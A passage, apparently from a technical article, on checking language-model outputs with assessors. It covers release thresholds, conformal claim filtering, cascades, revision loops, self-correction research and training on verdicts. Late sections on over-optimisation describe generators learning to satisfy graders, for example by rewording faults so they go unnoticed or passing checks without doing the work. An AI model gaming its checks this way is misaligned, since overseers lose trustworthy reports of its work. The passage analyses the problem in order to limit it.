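Withholding also can't increase the number of correct answers. The weaker generator wrote 800 correct answers, and the system released 720 of them. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a November 2026 benchmark of six kinds of check, likewise found that voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. The article recommends replacing generation with fixed lookups where possible, and tracking how much usable output a system produces as well as its accuracy.

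### Setting the threshold from costs

An assessor that returns a score leaves the orchestrator to decide how high the score must be. Suppose the score q is a well-calibrated probability that the answer is correct. Let C be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and W the cost of withholding an answer, both compared with releasing a correct one. The system should release the answer when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of withholding:

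(1 − q) × C < W, or equivalently q > 1 − W/C

If a shop's chatbot withholds an answer to a question, an employee might spend $2 worth of time answering it. If a wrong answer about refunds costs the shop $40 on average, the chatbot should answer only when the chance of error is below 5%.

The same rule applies to benchmarks. Most score wrong answers and abstentions alike, so C equals W and a model can always expect to score higher by guessing. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. An abstention is 1 point worse than a correct answer and an error is 2 points worse, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

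The relative harm of errors and withheld answers also determines whether a simple accept or reject verdict should change what the system does. In the 1,000-answer example, a rejected answer has a 67% chance of being wrong if it came from the weaker generator and a 14% chance if it came from the better one. If withholding an answer does a fifth as much harm as releasing a wrong one, the system should withhold rejected answers only when their chance of being wrong is above 20%. It should therefore withhold the weaker generator's rejected answers but release the better generator's. Since the system would release the better generator's answers whatever the verdict, the developer could save money by not using the assessor with that generator.

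All of this depends on calibration. If answers with a score of 95% are right only 85% of the time, the shop's 5% limit will let through answers with three times the intended risk. Developers can avoid relying on the stated probabilities by trying several thresholds on labelled answers and choosing the one with the lowest total cost.

### How often models guess

A generator could in principle do this job itself by answering "I don't know" when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models fail to do so, using factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

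incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 figures for the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model with a rate of 50% may still answer most questions correctly.

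The published scores also make it possible to work out approximate answer rates and error rates. The table ignores partly correct answers:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Answer rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% |

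Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones. So Opus is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers of the four models, but about one in eight of its answers is wrong.

A model's tendency to guess also changes between versions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A developer who relied on the model itself to abstain would therefore have had a different safeguard after each upgrade, whereas a separate assessor lets the developer set the threshold for releasing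 an answer.

### Removing doubtful claims

Withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful date wastes the rest of it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to remove individual claims and guarantee how often the remaining text is free of errors. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores from any model into decisions with a known error rate. The method has four steps:

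1. Collect n questions like the ones the system will face. Generate an answer to each, split it into claims, score every claim, and label it true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
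4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and join them into a text.

Suppose nine labelled answers give the thresholds 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. If the developer wants 80% of answers to be free of false claims, α is 0.2 and k is 8, so the threshold is 0.70. For a 90% target, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.90. This is what would happen to the earlier answer about the Gregorian calendar, with invented scores:

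| Claim | Score | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Gregory XIII introduced the calendar | 0.95 | keep | keep |
| The calendar dates from 1582 | 0.85 | keep | remove |
| Britain adopted it in 1752 | 0.80 | keep | remove |
| Britain skipped ten days | 0.65 | remove | remove |
| George II privately disliked it | 0.30 | remove | remove |

At the higher target, the system removes two true claims as well as the doubtful ones. A 95% target would require a tenth threshold, but nine labelled questions give only nine, so the system would have to remove every claim. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled questions, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

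The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes that the new question and the labelled ones are "exchangeable", meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. The threshold that the new answer needs is then equally likely to fall in any of n + 1 positions among the others. It falls at or below position k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the system would then have to remove far more true claims.

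A 90% target means that about 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims, which is different from 90% of claims being true. The target is an average over questions, so answers about one subject may contain false claims much more often than answers about another. It is also an average over the possible sets of labelled questions used to set the threshold. When Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds using 25 questions at a time, the achieved rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets.

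Developers can set separate thresholds for different subjects. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for subgroups of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates each group on its own examples, but groups with few examples get stricter thresholds and lose more text.

### How much text is lost

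Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. To score a claim, they generated five more answers and counted how many contained it. In biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from roughly 25% to 80%. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

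The filtered biographies were vaguer but still readable. In the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, filtering removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail* and his books on politics.

Filtering can remove many more claims when a system answers questions from documents. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that search up to three times per question, using what they find to write the next query. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini each answered 60 questions from three datasets. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers contained only supported claims. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

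Much of the apparent improvement came from empty answers, which count as successes because they contain no unsupported claims. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with only supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |
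| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |

On TriviaQA, a higher target made the remaining answers more reliable. On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed most of the answers but barely improved the rest. At 95%, users would have received about 10 answers per 100 questions, and 3 of those would have contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee still held because the other 90 answers were empty.

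The scoring method may explain the poor result. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by its similarity to a retrieved document and that document's similarity to the question. An unsupported claim on the right subject can score highly on both. The threshold was also sensitive to individual claims because there were few labelled questions. With 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the set determined the threshold.

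The same model wrote the answers and the labels, so the labels may contain errors too. If the model marks an unsupported claim as supported, the guarantee covers agreement with its labels, not with the facts.

### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee can fail when the system changes or users ask different kinds of questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by setting thresholds with labelled claims from GPT-4 and applying them to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without false claims sometimes fell below the target, most noticeably in mathematics. Some scoring methods stayed above the target with Qwen3-4B, but they removed many more true claims and performed less well with other models.

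They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones that the model might have written. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the proportion of false claims rose. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A developer can't usually know in advance how many such claims to expect.

A better score reduces the amount of text lost, and a small model can produce one. In the same study, a DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, trained to judge whether a document supports a claim, did about as well as language models that rated each claim. Chen and colleagues say it needed over 100 times less computing than gpt-oss-20b, although their estimates for a single call imply about 30 times less.

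### Escalating to a stronger model

A system can send a rejected answer's question to a more expensive model instead of withholding the answer. This arrangement is called a cascade. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap model, c_A the cost of the assessor, c₂ the cost of the strong model, and r the share of answers that the assessor rejects. The expected cost per question is

c₁ + c_A + r × c₂

This is cheaper than always using the strong model if c₁ + c_A is less than (1 − r) × c₂.

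The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), gives average costs per task from Artificial Analysis' main index. They are $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol, $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose Sol is right on 80% of a company's tasks, and the assessor costs as much as Sol and has the acceptance rates used above. It rejects 24% of the answers:

| Strong model | Cost of using it every time | Cost of the cascade |
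|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.00 | $2.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $26.54 | $8.39 |

The cascade saves about a quarter of the cost with Astra and two-thirds with Fable. If the assessor rejected more than half of Sol's answers, using Astra from the start would be cheaper.

False acceptances limit the accuracy of a cascade. If the assessor checks 1,000 answers and accepts 40 wrong ones, those 40 questions never reach the strong model, so even a perfect strong model could raise accuracy only to 96%. As in best-of-N selection, false rejections do less harm, because the question gets another attempt.

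In practice the strong model will also make mistakes, especially because it receives harder questions than average. A model that is right on 92% of all 1,000 questions might be right on only 70% of the 240 that reach it. The cascade would then get 888 answers right (720 from the cheap model and 168 from the strong one), compared with 800 for the cheap model alone and 920 for the strong model alone. Whether the saving justifies 32 more errors than the strong model alone would make depends on how much harm an error does.

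An assessor model that predicts success from the question alone can send hard questions straight to the strong model, which avoids the cost of running the cheap one on them first. Pacchiardi and colleagues studied how well their generic assessor could choose the most suitable language model for a task.

### Escalating to a person

Human review has a similar cost formula, but the number of reviewers doesn't rise automatically when more answers need checking. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and the reviewers make no mistakes. This is how much work the two generators in the 1,000-answer example would create:

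| | 800 correct | 980 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent for review | 240 | 114 |
| Total review time | 40 hours | 19 hours |
| Errors found | 160 | 16 |
| Review time per error found | 15 minutes | 71 minutes |

The better generator creates less work overall, but reviewers spend almost five times as long for each error they find. They also see about six correct answers for every wrong one, which may affect how carefully they read.

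If reviewers have time for only 100 answers, the orchestrator should send them the ones with the highest expected cost. Sending the answers with the lowest scores would find the most errors but could miss the most harmful ones. A 60% chance of a $20 mistake has an expected cost of $12, while a 10% chance of a $1,000 mistake has an expected cost of $100. Reviewers should therefore check the second answer first, even though it is more likely to be correct. When the queue is full, the orchestrator can release the remaining answers that have a low expected cost and withhold the others until a reviewer is free.

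Reviewers can sometimes save more work by fixing the cause of repeated uncertainty than by settling cases one at a time. In *LLM Flip-Flops* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), Dianhuan Lin of the software company Datadog describes models that label the same computer activity malicious on one run and harmless on the next. These reversals tend to occur where the evidence is incomplete or the policy is ambiguous, and human experts may also disagree about these cases. Lin suggests using the reversals to decide where to ask for human feedback, clarify a policy or correct a label. Clarifying a policy could settle many similar cases at once.

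In regulated work, a company may want a person involved even when the assessor is confident. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes a design for drafting suspicious-activity reports, which banks use to alert the authorities to possible financial crime. The design combines two layers of automated judging with human involvement, and developers test each new version against a reference dataset before releasing it. They could also use this test to reset the threshold for human review, since a better generator changes both the number of answers in the queue and the share that are wrong.

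## Sending verdicts back for revision and training

A rejected answer is often mostly right, and the assessor may have listed what is wrong with it. The orchestrator can send that list to the generator and request a new draft. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the generator, which affects all its later answers. Both uses can produce correct answers that the generator did not write at first, but they can also lead it to satisfy the assessor without improving the answer.

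### The revision loop

A revision loop has four steps:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The assessor checks the draft and lists its faults.
3. If there are faults, the orchestrator sends them back with the draft, and the generator writes a new one.
4. The loop stops when the assessor accepts a draft or when the system reaches a limit on rounds.

The limit matters because the generator can't fix every fault, and each round costs money.

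"Outcomes", a feature that Anthropic announced for its Claude agents in May 2026, runs this loop for paying developers. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer describes the task for the agent that does the work, here called the writer, and supplies a rubric for the grader. The grader has its own context window, so it reads the finished work without seeing the writer's reasoning. It marks each criterion separately and explains any failure to the writer. The default limit is three rounds and the maximum is 20. If the writer reaches the limit, grading stops and the developer has to decide what to do with a draft that hasn't passed.

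Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, demonstrate the loop on a one-page brief about the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. Their rubric lists seven topics and says what counts as covering each one. The grader must also open every cited page, find the quoted words, and judge whether they support the claim. The brief passed on the third draft, after about 13 minutes:

| Draft | Topics covered | Faults the grader reported |
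|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 7 | No figure for the fees that utilities charge for peak power use; a charging company's loss cited to a news article |
| Second | 6 of 7 | The loss cited to a press release instead of an annual or quarterly report |
| Third | 7 of 7 | None |

The task description required only "named-operator economics", and the news article would have met that requirement. The second and third drafts were better because the rubric specified which document to cite.

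Even so, the grader seems to have missed a fault in the third draft. The quotation cited for the company's loss is only a financial table's heading, with no loss figure. The linked page is the company's income statement, so the number may well be right, but the rubric required the quoted words to back the claim. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric requires them to produce evidence. Their grader also ran on the same model as the writer, and a separate context window doesn't remove errors that both are prone to make.

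Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that outcomes raised task success by "up to 10 points" over a standard prompting loop. That is the largest gain in percentage points, not the average. It also reports "+8.4%" for Word documents and "+10.1%" for PowerPoint files, without giving the starting rates or saying whether these are percentage points. If 60% of the Word documents had succeeded before, the new rate would be 68.4% if the gain is in percentage points, but only 65.0% if it is relative.

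### When a round of revision helps

A round of revision can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let x be the share of answers that are right before the round. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the spoil rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. After the round, the share of right answers is

x + (1 − x) × fix rate − x × spoil rate

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right at first. The rates are invented for illustration:

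| | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Spoil rate | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 120 | 18 |
| Right answers spoiled | 14 | 84 |
| Share right afterwards | 0.806 | 0.634 |

Each rate depends on both the assessor and the generator. Loop A's fix rate of 0.40 could come from an assessor that flags 80% of wrong answers and a generator that fixes half of the flagged ones. Its spoil rate of 0.02 could come from an assessor that flags 4% of right answers and a generator that spoils half of the flagged ones.

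A model given a precise list of its errors may still fail to correct them. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under strict rules, a program showed models exactly which rules they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, the highest rate of any model, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the condition for a round to help:

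fix rate > (x / (1 − x)) × spoil rate

The multiplier x/(1 − x) is 3 when 75% of answers are right and 19 when 95% are, so revision becomes riskier as the generator improves. If loop A started with 980 right answers out of 1,000, it would fix 8 wrong answers and spoil about 20 right ones.

The source of the feedback matters too. Reitich gave one small model's worked solutions to another model, which then solved the same 500 arithmetic problems again. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 problems wrong that it had previously solved, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and got 10 previously solved problems wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

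### The dispute over self-correction

In early 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, disagreed. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, without any outside information. They then repeated the test using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test:

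| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key prevents the model from revising a right answer, so the spoil rate is zero and the last column can't be lower than the first. On a multiple-choice test, the key also lets the model try another option whenever it is wrong. Huang and colleagues argued that some of the earlier successes depended on an answer key, which a real user wouldn't have.

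GPT-4's lower score on GSM8K after review also shows how hard it is to improve a high score. It answered 191 of 200 problems correctly at first and 183 after one review. Reitich calculates that it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, because it had only nine wrong answers to fix. At that starting accuracy, getting 5% of the right answers wrong on review would lower the score even if the model fixed every wrong one.

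Huang and colleagues also objected that researchers should compare revision with other methods that use the same amount of computing. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem, using nine responses, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K, but a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Huang and colleagues further objected that the feedback prompt sometimes contained instructions missing from the first prompt. In a constrained writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without revision, and revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

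Revision seems to work better on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. Self-Refine, one of the 2023 methods that Huang and colleagues criticised, raised GPT-4's score for dialogue responses from 25.4% to 74.6%, according to results reproduced in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026). Its gains on reasoning tasks were smaller. Revision can usually improve the first draft of a friendly reply, but not a sum that is already correct.

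### Feedback that contains outside evidence

A generator is more likely to find its mistakes if the assessor gives it new information. *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Augmenter, a system that retrieves documents for ChatGPT to use in its reply. The system then checks whether the reply is consistent with those documents, and prompts ChatGPT for another if it isn't.

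The researchers measured how much the replies overlapped with the documents a human had used. On customer-service questions, ChatGPT alone scored 31.3%. Adding retrieved documents raised this to 34.1%, and feedback raised it to 37.4%. Feedback helped more when the researchers supplied the right documents directly, raising the score from 45.6% to 52.8%.

However, low overlap with the documents was also one of the signals for requesting a new reply, so the loop was partly optimizing the measure used to evaluate it. The customer-service replies scored worse with feedback on BLEU, which measures similarity to a human reply, falling from 4.8% to 3.9% with retrieved documents. On news conversations, both overlap and BLEU improved.

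In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator judges an agent's attempt at a task. If the attempt fails, a language model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the agent tries again with its last few lessons in view. The evaluator can be as simple as a hand-written rule. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, the rule triggered a new lesson if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over repeated trials. In Python programming, it ran its code against tests it had written itself and solved 91% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4.

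Bhattacharjya and colleagues classify Reflexion's assessor as "verbal", but much of the judging in these experiments came from a fixed rule and from running code. On a third task, answering questions from Wikipedia, the evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one. Huang and colleagues objected to this use of an answer key. Because the verdicts came from the key, the 20-point improvement on that task is evidence that an agent can learn from accurate verdicts, but not that it can produce them.

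### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and often check their work as they go. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, including several of this kind, without giving them outside feedback. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. These are some of the results, with an ordinary model in the first row and reasoning models in the others:

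| Model and test | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, arithmetic | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal inference | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal inference | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

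The reasoning models in the table changed few right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4 still lost accuracy on arithmetic because it had started at 92.5% and had few wrong answers to fix. Llama changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points, because it had few right answers to begin with. A limit on reasoning length also cut off about half of Phi-4's first attempts at arithmetic, so its results might differ with a higher limit.

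Zhang also tried to predict when revision would help, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On reading questions, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On causal inference, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it unchanged. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

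The benefit of self-correction seems to depend more on how easily a model can check its own answer than on whether it is a reasoning model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Self-correction raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

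On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which are much harder to check, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. It corrected its answers to 15% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, losing almost two-thirds of the answers it had originally got right. It improved overall only because it started with so many wrong answers to correct.

A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a DeepSeek model. Other errors included setting up the problem wrongly, which a model is less likely to notice by rereading its work. Longer reasoning can even entrench such a mistake. In *CCTU*, turning on thinking mode raised the correction rates of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and two other models, but lowered those of some others. The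 researchers attribute the lower rates to these models continuing to defend a wrong approach.

### Additional rounds

If the fix and spoil rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach a limit:

limit = fix rate / (fix rate + spoil rate)

Loop A in the illustration would rise from 70% to 81%, 87% and 90% over three rounds, with a limit of 95%. Loop B would keep falling towards 33%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the general formula for accuracy after t rounds:

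accuracy = limit − αᵗ × (limit − initial accuracy)

In this illustration, α is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. For loop A, α is 0.58, so the gap to the limit shrinks by 42% each round.

Real loops tend to slow down sooner because the easiest errors are fixed first. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated instead. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested how well GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired their own programs using feedback from running the code. The first retry produced 53% of the total improvement. Of the attempts that never recovered, 38% to 49% reproduced the same wrong program ten times. Showing the models the full history of their attempts didn't raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points on the hardest problems.

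In that study, revision was 36 times more likely to fix a failed program if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. Revision therefore helped mostly with tasks that the model could already solve sometimes. For those tasks, sampling and testing a few more answers might have worked as well.

Extra rounds of revision also create more chances for a correct answer to be wrongly flagged. *ExeCRE* (2026) studied loops in which a model writes both the program and the tests. A wrong test can flag a correct program and trigger a needless rewrite. ExeCRE estimates the reliability of the reference programs it uses to generate tests, and excludes tests from any program that scores below 0.95. With this filter, neither GPT-5.2 nor DeepSeek-V3.2 lost accuracy in the early rounds.

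### Verdicts as a training reward

Training the generator on verdicts can improve its future first drafts, while revision improves only one answer at a time. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes many answers, the assessor scores them, and a training program adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simple reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same question. Kwok and colleagues point out that if all of these answers are wrong, they all get a reward of 0, and the generator learns nothing from the question.

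They filled this gap with the averaged judge scores described earlier. Suppose four wrong answers get judge scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0.3, so training would favour the last answer, which may contain the most sound reasoning, and discourage the first two. The full reward adds a weighted judge score to points for a correct answer and the right format:

reward = correctness + format + β × judge score

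On the MATH benchmark, this reward let Qwen3-8B reach the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. The gain was larger on a robotics task, where a judge scored the robot's progress from images of each attempt. The robot needed about 1.8 times fewer training steps to reach the same success rate, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. These comparisons count only training steps, not the compute used to run the judge.

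### Training the generator and the assessor together

Rewarding a correct final answer doesn't work for proofs, because the theorem already states the conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The model listed each proof's faults and scored it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors, or 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. During training, the model received a higher reward the closer its score was to a mathematician's.

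Under this reward, the assessor could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score, even if it invented the faults that justified it. Shao and colleagues fixed this by training a second assessor, the "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported faults were real. When they included its verdict in the reward, the average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it may reflect a better match to what the meta-verifier scores highly.

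The researchers then used the assessor to train a generator, which wrote a proof followed by a critique of its own work. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate assessor easily found flaws. The new reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × critique score

with no reward at all if the format was wrong. The critique score depended on how accurately the generator marked its own proof and whether the faults it listed were real. The table shows why honesty pays, assuming that everything else about the critique is sound:

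| Proof | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed (0) | 1 | 0 |

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to detect, so the assessor needed new training examples. The system produced these by marking each new proof many times and having the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two training rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely.

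The finished model combined the two roles in a large revision loop. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem, marked each one 64 times, and revised the best using the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds. This way it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results are stronger evidence than the researchers' comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their own trained assessor marked.

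### Learning to satisfy the assessor

An assessor's score reflects both the quality of an answer and the assessor's own mistakes. Pushing scores higher produces better answers at first, but eventually it also produces answers that score well because the assessor is wrong about them. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen both when developers train a generator on the scores and when a system searches through many answers without training.

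Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a small model and tracked the score from the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the formula

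true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here a and b depend on the small model, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's usual ones. It is the square root of a quantity called KL divergence, which for the best of N answers is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the results would be:

| Answers drawn | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
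| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

In this illustration, choosing the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers works no better than choosing the highest-scoring of six. Additional answers eventually lower the success rate, whereas at the sampling ceiling described earlier they only stop helping.

A revision loop applies the same pressure because it stops at the first acceptance. Suppose a grader has a 20% chance of accepting a particular fault each time it grades a draft. If the writer never fixes the fault and the verdicts are independent, the draft has a 67% chance of passing within five gradings. The real figure would probably be lower, since a grader that spots a fault once is likely to spot it again. But a writer that receives detailed feedback can learn to word the fault so that the grader misses it.

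Over-optimised agents can cheat by passing the check without doing the work. Some of the recorded passes that Sediqin and colleagues audited may be examples, because their checks could not trace the answers to real work. Developers who reward such passes in training may reinforce whatever shortcut produced them.

### Limiting over-optimisation

The most direct remedy is to stop the training or search while true quality is still rising. The developer can find that point only by measuring quality with a second check that plays no part in either, such as expert marking of a sample. Gao and colleagues also tested a common alternative, a penalty that discourages the generator from moving far from its original behaviour, but in their experiments it worked no better than stopping early.

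A better assessor delays the problem. In the same study, the true score climbed higher before it fell when reward models were larger and had more training data. An assessor that stays the same while the generator improves will fall behind, so Shao and colleagues retrained theirs on the generator's newest proofs. They didn't report a comparison with an unchanged assessor, so their results don't show how much the retraining contributed.

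Developers can also make each verdict depend on evidence that the generator doesn't control. Nowicki and Bhat recommend making the grader open the source or trace the formula before it passes a criterion, and listing forbidden shortcuts in the rubric. Their evidence is a single run, in which this approach caught the press release but apparently not the empty quotation. They add that a grader that is too strict only adds an extra round, while a lenient one lets a bad draft through. That holds if the writer leaves correct work alone. If the writer tends to spoil correct work, the orchestrator should keep each earlier draft and replace it only when a separate check finds the new version better.

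## Whether verdicts help people trust the right answers

Sometimes the user has to act on the verdict. A chatbot may show its answer beside a confidence score, a warning or a list of faults, and let the user decide whether to accept it. An assessor can make the system more reliable by catching errors before anyone sees them. It can also make people trust the system more, whether or not that trust is warranted. Reliance is appropriate when trust matches reliability, so that people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes under-reliance as understudied and potentially just as harmful.

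### When trust rises and decisions get worse

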